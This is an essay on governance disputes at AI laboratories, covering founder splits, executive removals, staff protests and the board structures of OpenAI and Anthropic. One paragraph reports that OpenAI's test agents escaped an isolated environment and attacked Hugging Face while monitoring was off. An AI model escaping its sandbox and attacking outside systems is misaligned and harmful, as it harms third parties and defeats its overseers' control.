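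Both sides chose extracts that helped them, but the accounts are largely compatible. The emails are strong evidence that Musk sought control, and the journal is strong evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company without him. Neither shows that the other founders had by then decided to take the nonprofit's assets, and Brockman wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

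Musk's departure was unusual because hardly anyone followed him. OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla, although the researcher Andrej Karpathy had already moved there in 2017. Musk told OpenAI's staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but he did not start xAI until 2023. At xAI he got the control his OpenAI co-founders had refused him. In February 2026 he merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, much as he had once wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

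### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six others. They included his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI; Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3; and Jack Clark, who had been policy director.

OpenAI described the departures as friendly and said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the disagreement was over how to take Microsoft's investment and sell AI products responsibly, and that opposition to either was not why they left. He pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself, and said he had decided it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

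Sutskever's testimony that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired makes the dispute sound more like a contest for power. Sutskever was the chief scientist, so he had his own reasons to dislike that plan. But both men could be right, since someone who thinks an organization is handling a dangerous technology badly will want more authority over it. Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's conditions, but Amodei could reasonably have concluded that Altman would never agree to them.

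Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic. He and his co-founders later gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to choose some of its directors, and did not keep the kind of control that Musk had wanted.

### Sutskever's and Murati's companies

Sutskever had clearly lost a fight. He gave up his board seat in the November 2023 settlement, stayed away from OpenAI's office, and resigned in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation soon after, and Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually being hollowed out. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, but Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI safely. Sutskever's polite statement is weak evidence of what he believed, because OpenAI was then pressing departing employees to sign lifetime promises not to disparage it.

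In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple AI executive (Hetzner, 2024). They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. That plan suggests that Sutskever had come to dislike commercial pressure, although his 2023 memo had mostly concerned Altman's management.

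SSI has not published its founders' voting rights. Gross was its first chief executive, but the technical team reported to Sutskever throughout. In 2025 SSI rejected Meta's offer to buy it, though a sale would have quickly made its founders and investors a great deal of money. Sutskever therefore seems to have had considerable effective power even before he became chief executive.

Murati's departure is the most doubtful case of one caused by conflict. She stayed at OpenAI for ten months after Altman's return, and when she left in September 2024 she said she wanted time for her own exploration. She had complained about Altman's management since 2022, and he was harder to challenge than ever after the crisis, so she may well have given up on changing anything. But no public evidence shows that she lost a particular fight in 2024.

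Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 people, most of them from OpenAI. Its other founders are usually listed as Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Lilian Weng, John Schulman and Andrew Tulloch. Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. If so, the other directors cannot dismiss her the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she reflected on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks, a criticism that would also apply to her own company if the reports about her vote are correct.

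### Founders who left the rival companies

Control over a company did not help these chief executives keep their co-founders. The known position in early December 2026 was:

| Company | Original founders | Founders remaining | Last known departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 12 | 1 (Musk) | March 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | 2 (Murati and Schulman) | July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 2 (Sutskever and Levy) | June 2025 |
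| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | None |

xAI had 12 founders including Musk, though some reports leave him out and count 11. In February 2026, Jimmy Ba became the sixth to leave, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Within about seven weeks, the other five besides Musk had left too. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) identifies the last two as Manuel Kroiss, who led the first stage of model training, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator".

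The reasons given for the xAI co-founders' departures vary. OpenAI recruited Kyle Kosic, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. Greg Yang left because of Lyme disease and wrote that he had noticed the symptoms only after he pushed himself hard "building xAI" and weakened his immune system (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026)). Ba wrote that he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a phrase that does not give a specific reason.

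Musk presented the turnover as part of fixing xAI. After Ba and another co-founder left, he reorganized the company into four teams and told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He may have wanted some of the founders gone. But he had controlled xAI from the start, so if it was badly built, he was responsible for much of that. The merger with SpaceX could also have made leaving easier, if founders expected to be able to sell their shares after a stock market listing.

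Sutskever told SSI's staff and investors that Gross's time there "has been winding down" and that Gross had formally left on 29 June 2025. The message, which SSI (2025) posted on its website, thanked Gross for his early contributions and did not mention a dispute. Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025) cites sources who said Gross had joined Meta to lead its AI products division. Meta had wanted to buy SSI but hired its chief executive instead. Gross may also have been more interested in products than SSI was, since it planned not to sell any. His departure did not obviously weaken SSI. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would help increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, and still described Sutskever and Levy as SSI's leaders.

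The departures from Thinking Machines were much more acrimonious. Tulloch had already left for Meta in late 2025, after first turning it down. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo announced less than an hour later that OpenAI had hired him. Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz went with him.

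*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told her staff she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". But Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did "not share these concerns" about his ethics. Zoph did not comment publicly.

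Simo also said that OpenAI had been working on the hiring for several weeks. This supports her claim that Zoph was leaving anyway, but it doesn't show whether he had done anything wrong. Murati could have had both a genuine complaint and a reason to act on it that week. Outsiders cannot judge the allegation without details.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money. The researcher said there had also been some frustration over the company's product plans, though it had eased, and suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. The company was reportedly discussing a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike seeing founders leave.

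Weng resigned on 28 July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to the company to work on using AI to build better AI (Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). A larger employer might be less exhausting than a start-up that had lost three founders, so her new job does not necessarily contradict her explanation. In September 2026 Tulloch was leaving Meta, for reasons that Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, could not establish.

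None of the departures from SSI and Thinking Machines led to a new laboratory. Gross and Tulloch joined Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Weng returned to OpenAI, which they had left to build a rival.

Four companies are too few to show that founders stay where they share control, even though Anthropic kept all seven of its founders and Musk lost all 11 of his cofounders. Anthropic has also been much more successful than Thinking Machines. Kahn and Goldman point out that younger laboratories cannot match the cash that established ones pay, struggle to get enough chips, and offer shares that employees may not be able to sell for years. Distributing votes differently would not change these disadvantages.

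### The case for and against splits

A split lets people act on a view that they could not get their company to adopt. Amodei runs one of the three laboratories that Kahn and Goldman treat as the established leaders, where he can try his own approach to releasing models instead of spending years arguing with Altman about it. Sutskever, who could not have made OpenAI give up products, started a company without any.

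The possibility of a split should make leaders listen to senior AI researchers, who can threaten to leave more credibly than most workers. SSI raised $1 billion within three months of its launch, and Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first round. Each new laboratory also gives dissatisfied researchers another place to go. Schulman, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines six months later.

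But companies can respond to this threat with money rather than changes in policy. The best-documented responses are very large pay offers and letting employees sell their shares sooner. These may keep a researcher who is tempted by a rival's salary, but they don't resolve a disagreement over safety. If the researchers who care most about that disagreement are also the least swayed by money, they are the ones who will leave.

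When dissenting researchers leave, the balance of opinion inside the company can shift. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think it releases models too quickly, and 20 of them leave to start a competitor. The share who object falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining ten have fewer allies and more reason to leave, so exit (leaving) has weakened voice (objecting from within), as in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways.

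More laboratories also mean more people who can make a dangerous decision. If a single company has a 10% chance of releasing a model it should have held back, five such companies acting independently have a 41% chance that at least one does so (1 − 0.9⁵). If the original company's chance stays at 10% and the four new companies have a 2% chance each, the combined chance is still about 17%. Splits reduce this risk only if they make the original company more cautious, for example by setting a standard that customers or regulators come to expect.

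The strongest reply is the one Sutskever and Brockman gave Musk in 2017, that nobody should be able to control AGI alone. Several competing laboratories make such control less likely, and a researcher who distrusts a chief executive can refuse to work for that person without leaving the field. People will therefore tend to favor splits if they worry more about one person's power than about a race between laboratories.

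OpenAI's loss from the Anthropic split became clearer in 2023, because some of the senior people most likely to sympathize with a board that distrusted Altman had left three years earlier. If they had stayed, they might still have signed the letter to save the company, and Amodei might have fallen out with the directors too. But the directors would have had a possible successor to Altman inside the company, rather than having to call a competitor about one.

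## Executives removed from above in large AI organizations

In a large company, an executive in a dispute usually has a superior who can settle it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, can take a laboratory away from its head by changing who reports to whom, without a vote of the directors. His own position is safe as long as he keeps the support of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had formal authority over Altman but lacked the power to enforce it. A chief executive like Pichai normally has both the authority and the power to remove a subordinate, so the board is seldom involved.

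A superior can remove an executive by dismissing them. The superior can also let the executive keep a job, sometimes with a grander title, but give their staff and decisions to someone else. When a company merges two units, one of their heads usually ends up below the other. In a negotiated exit, the two sides agree on a date and how to describe the departure, and perhaps on an advisory role or an investment in the executive's next company.

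Announcements often blur these differences because vagueness helps the executive find another good job and helps the company keep its remaining staff calm. Reporting lines are better evidence than titles. An executive whose former subordinates now report to someone else has lost authority, though the executive may have welcomed the change.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had objected and why, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google could not meet them. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation immediately. It also cited an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues.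 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, called her departure a resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Gebru's description of her departure is better than Google's, because she had offered to discuss a date and Google chose it for her. But she had also threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did three years later. Unlike them, she made the threat alone, and her managers were content for her to go.

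Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologized for the effect on staff and promised a review, but did not concede that the decision was wrong. In February 2021 Google put the team under a different executive, Marian Croak, and dismissed Mitchell on the day it announced new procedures for handling senior employees' departures.

Mitchell had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Many employers would dismiss someone for that, and outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the files were. But she was collecting them because of the earlier dispute, so the two departures are hard to separate. In response to the protest, Google gave the team a new supervisor and changed some procedures, but Gebru did not return. Within three months the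 team had lost both its leaders.

### DeepMind's loss of independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its founders, went on leave in August 2019, which DeepMind described as a break after ten hectic years. That December he moved to a policy job at Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff, and that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties before the leave. Suleyman said he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard, and apologized.

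DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, so that one corporation would not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. The founders had little to bargain with, since Google owned the company and paid for its computing power. They could have left, but DeepMind's code and machines would have stayed with Google. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the kind of legal independence DeepMind's founders wanted, but it still reinstated Sam Altman days after firing him in 2023.

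In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, led the combined Google DeepMind, and Dean, who had led Google's AI work, became chief scientist, according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Hassabis gained a much larger staff but also became responsible for the models in Google's products, which gave Pichai more reason to intervene if they fell behind.

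On 5 August 2026, with the Gemini 3.5 Pro model months late, Google announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, which left Google DeepMind without a chief executive of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

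Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing a role" that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. According to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), however, three DeepMind engineers thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

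Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. That is compatible with the engineers' account, since an executive can lose duties gradually before the company changes the titles. Hassabis may well have wanted to give up management, but DeepMind still lost a head who was a founder and had a chief executive's title. Its next head will be one of Pichai's senior vice presidents.

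Dean's departure, announced the same day, was a negotiated exit. He left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. Alphabet is investing in the company and supplying it with computing power. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). There is no good evidence that Google pushed Dean out, and Alphabet's investment makes that less likely.

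### Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon

Zuckerberg holds enough votes that no one can challenge his control of Meta. After a disappointing response to Meta's Llama 4 models in 2025, he had the company pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hire its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR, the research laboratory that Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, kept his title as chief AI scientist but began reporting to the 28-year-old Wang.

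In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared Wang's new model-building team. The next month LeCun announced he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was spending enormous sums on them. He later told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced in research and that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do. Meta had not dismissed him, but it had put someone else in charge of his laboratory. His departure also resembled a split, although he said Meta would partner with the new company.

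John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018 to lead its AI work, lost his duties in stages. In March 2025, Apple delayed an improved version of Siri, its voice assistant. Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook, the chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products and had moved Siri to another executive. Apple soon took its robotics team away from him as well. In December it announced that he would become an adviser and retire in the spring of 2026. It divided his remaining staff among other executives and hired Amar Subramanya as a vice president, one level further from Cook than Giannandrea had been.

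Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. In March 2026, Nadella put the consumer and business versions of the Copilot assistant under Jacob Andreou, who reports to Nadella, and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models. At Amazon, Rohit Prasad, who had led work on advanced models, left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis began 2026 in charge of a larger group that combined models with chips and quantum computing. Neither company described its change as a criticism. Narrowing an executive's role can be a sensible way to use a specialist, and without evidence of how the executives felt, outsiders should hesitate to call either case a removal.

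### OpenAI's departures in 2026

By 2026 Altman's position at OpenAI was roughly as secure as Pichai's at Google, and three of his senior executives left within about five weeks that summer. The changes had begun in April, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and operations, went on medical leave and Greg Brockman took over product in her absence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, to a job coordinating "special projects". Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer and a former head of Slack, filled in for both.

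Simo stepped down on 9 July to become a part-time adviser. She wrote that a chronic illness she had lived with for seven years had worsened badly, and that recovery would be "much longer and more complex" than she had expected (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*). There is no good reason to doubt this, since she had already been on leave for three months and nothing public suggests that Altman or Brockman wanted her gone.

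Lightcap announced on 11 August that he was leaving OpenAI to "start something new". He wrote that he believed in the company "more than ever" and had been thinking for a few months about problems outside it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. That may be sincere, but those months began at about the time he lost the chief operating officer's job. He had also been at OpenAI since 2018, and Forlini thinks he probably made a great deal of money when the company bought back employees' shares. His departure looks voluntary, though losing duties in April probably made it easier.

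Accounts conflict on whether Dresser chose to leave OpenAI. On 13 August she wrote that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI" to pursue other opportunities, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason and thanked her for building its sales team. But The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman had phoned to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end. She had been in the job for eight months.

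The Information's version is more likely. OpenAI named her successor, Dali Rajic of the security company Wiz, on the day it announced her departure, and companies seldom find someone that senior in a few days. If Brockman did make the decision, she was dismissed and the announcement was negotiated.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an unnamed source who described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of "underperforming leadership". That is unfair to someone who left because of illness. It is also doubtful for Dresser, since OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July. However, one month is a short period, and a cheaper new model may have helped more than the sales team.

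Others left for less clear reasons. OpenAI hired Barret Zoph back from Thinking Machines in January, but he had left again by June. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had defended Altman against the old board, also left. People resign from a company of this size every month, and many of them now have shares worth millions of dollars, so it would be a mistake to treat all of these departures as one purge.

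Brockman gained from nearly every departure. In 2025 he had worked mainly on computing power and building models. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that his temporary responsibility for products became permanent when Simo left. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also took over the company's commercial side, and it was Brockman, not Altman, who commented publicly on Dresser's replacement. By late summer he oversaw ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, the business products and the data center program. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* called him effectively the day-to-day operational leader.

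Brockman still reports to Altman, who could in principle take all of this back. But the more of OpenAI Brockman runs, the more Altman depends on him to know what is happening there. OpenAI's directors depended on Altman in the same way before they dismissed him in 2023. Altman, though, has better reason than most chief executives to trust his deputy, because Brockman resigned in support of him within hours of the dismissal.

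### Why protest worked at OpenAI and mostly failed at Google

Google's employees have protested in much larger absolute numbers than OpenAI's. In 2018 about 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. In 2026 more than 580, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

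| Protest | Signers | Approximate share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018, against Project Maven | 4,000 | 5% | Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Google, 2020, over Gebru | 2,700 | 2% | New supervisor and procedures, no reinstatement |
| OpenAI, 2023, for Altman | 747 | 97% | Reinstatement |
| Google, 2026, against the Pentagon deal | 580 | Under 1% | Deal still in place in August |

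If one in five signers had left OpenAI in 2023, the company would have lost almost a fifth of its staff. If one in five of the 2026 signers had left Google, it would have lost about 116 of its roughly 190,000 employees. These figures understate the Google signers' importance, because a senior DeepMind researcher is much harder to replace than an average employee. But Google had already lost some of its best-known researchers that June, including Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. It could keep operating because it had income from search and advertising, while OpenAI had no comparable business.

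Google's researchers had plenty of good outside offers in 2026, so such offers alone do not explain the difference. Rivals recruited them one at a time, whereas Microsoft had offered to take OpenAI's whole staff. The people who left Google also had mixed reasons. Employees told Nolan that these included frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The departures hurt Google but were not exit threats, because nobody offered to stay if Pichai changed a particular decision.

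Moving to a competitor was also a poor way to object to the Pentagon deal, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar agreements. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to refuse. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after months of internal advocacy, during which he tried to enlist Dean. His resignation was a clear protest, but Google could manage without one researcher.

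The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's staff were trying to bring their chief executive back. Murati signed first and other executives joined her, so employees who signed were agreeing with many of the people who decided their promotions and pay, while Google's protesters were opposing the people who decided theirs. This also helps explain why OpenAI's staff were more united. By Monday evening, the career risk at OpenAI was in not signing, whereas a Google employee who privately agreed with the 2020 or 2026 letter had a career reason to stay quiet.

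Project Maven does not fit this explanation well, because a small minority opposed Google's leaders and largely won. The contract was worth little to Google, so giving it up cost little. Reinstating Altman cost OpenAI no revenue. By 2026, almost all of Google's rivals had entered the military market, and refusing such work had become expensive: the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it kept its restrictions. A protest therefore needs less force when the decision costs little to reverse, but the concession may not last once it becomes expensive.

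Some of DeepMind's London staff began a bid for union recognition in May 2026, the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. A union could make threats from staff more credible than those from individuals, because members could act together. But even if the staff won recognition by law, British rules would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over military contracts.

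OpenAI's staff might also find a second revolt harder than the first. The company had roughly 4,500 employees by July 2026, according to The Information's org chart, about six times as many as when they restored Altman. If they ever wanted to remove him instead, their own executives would oppose them, as Google's executives opposed its protesters.

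## Board design and the case for self-governance

Better rules could not have made OpenAI's staff loyal to the board in November 2023. But the board was also small, deadlocked and poorly informed because of how OpenAI had set it up. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market with a trust that elects most of its directors. Both companies present these arrangements as protection for their missions, but Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that nobody should rely on such protection.

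### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing it in October 2024. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, then pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later both accepted a revised plan. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and its investors' returns are no longer capped. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

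The foundation controls the company's board through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. This control does not depend on the size of its stake, which is about 26%, compared with about 27% for Microsoft. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors. New investors therefore cannot dilute the foundation's control. The foundation's directors could give up the Class N shares, but they must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

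On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, quotes his testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Its requests for more data had caused other delays, and he said nobody had pushed back. The directors of 2023 had no comparable record. However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed or for how long, and the committee has not yet shown that it can overcome resistance.

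The two boards overlap almost completely. As of September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The overlap matters more for decisions such as the terms of a stock market listing, where the same people would represent both the charity and the company, than for safety decisions, where the directors must put the mission first in both roles.

Delaware's conditions require that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors serve only on the foundation's board. California's version requires the second to be a "current" director, so a new recruit might satisfy Delaware but not California. With the deadline about a month away, OpenAI had not named anyone. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

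The foundation also holds OpenAI shares that were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If stopping a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Under the rules, directors must ignore that loss when they make decisions about safety, but people who run a charity may find a loss to the charity harder to ignore than a loss to Microsoft.

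In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible, and its monitoring system had not been running on those tests. OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier escapes. Kolter could not have learned of the attack any sooner through his right to the directors' papers, because OpenAI itself had not noticed what its agents were doing.

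OpenAI calls the new arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls it a substantial improvement on the first plan but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made a listing difficult. California could refuse, because ending the agreement requires both sides' written consent.

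### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose its governance structure, whereas OpenAI's grew out of a nonprofit that ran short of money. In 2023 Anthropic created a class of stock for a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising in stages to three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust can fill four of them. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

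The trust does not manage Anthropic or set its strategy, so it cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only elect directors who might do so. Its choices so far include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined in April 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, found that the trust's fourth seat was vacant in early October. The three directors not chosen by the trust were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Each side therefore had three directors and the chief executive could break ties, so the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to.

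Nothing public suggests that the trust has ever used its power against Anthropic's managers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Recent appointments support him, since the trustees now include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). But the criticism can go too far. OpenAI's board in 2023 had a director who specialized in AI policy and safety, but no one experienced in removing a chief executive. Narasimhan has run a large company in a heavily regulated industry.

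Most changes to the trust need the agreement of both the trustees and Anthropic's board, but large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic set those thresholds to rise as the trust gained power. The trust agreement is not public. Fried calls the stockholders' power a "kill switch" and approves of it, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will probably back off before a dispute becomes destructive. For the same reason, the trustees may give way when their resistance is most important to the mission.

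Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, divides votes and profits among five classes of stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
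| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name.

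The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic sells. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it, and if they cannot agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. Dario Amodei therefore cannot protect his job with his own vote, whereas Mostaque could at Stability AI. Four directors elected by the trust could dismiss him. But Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, which most Nasdaq companies must fill with independent directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls it.

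Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. They would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI staff who wanted their chief executive back in 2023 had to threaten to leave. A vote would be more orderly, and fewer people would need to bluff. But this arrangement also makes the trust's authority weakest when the founders and staff are on the same side, which is the situation OpenAI's directors faced.

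When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so that an outsider cannot replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic even without votes. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Together with the $117 billion from the sale, that cash would cover about 31% of the commitments, so the company needs continued revenue growth or more outside money. Two of its suppliers bought stock in the listing, Google about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years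 on the market asking investors for patience.

### Which rules would have changed November 2023

If a body like Anthropic's trust had been able to fill OpenAI's vacant seats, the board would not have shrunk to six or stayed deadlocked, and Altman would have gained less by pushing out Toner, because he could not have influenced who replaced her. The staff would probably still have revolted and demanded that every director resign, but the trustees would have chosen the replacements. In fact, the departing directors had to negotiate names with Altman while he consulted Microsoft. Trustees with this power would have had more effect on the settlement than on Altman's reinstatement.

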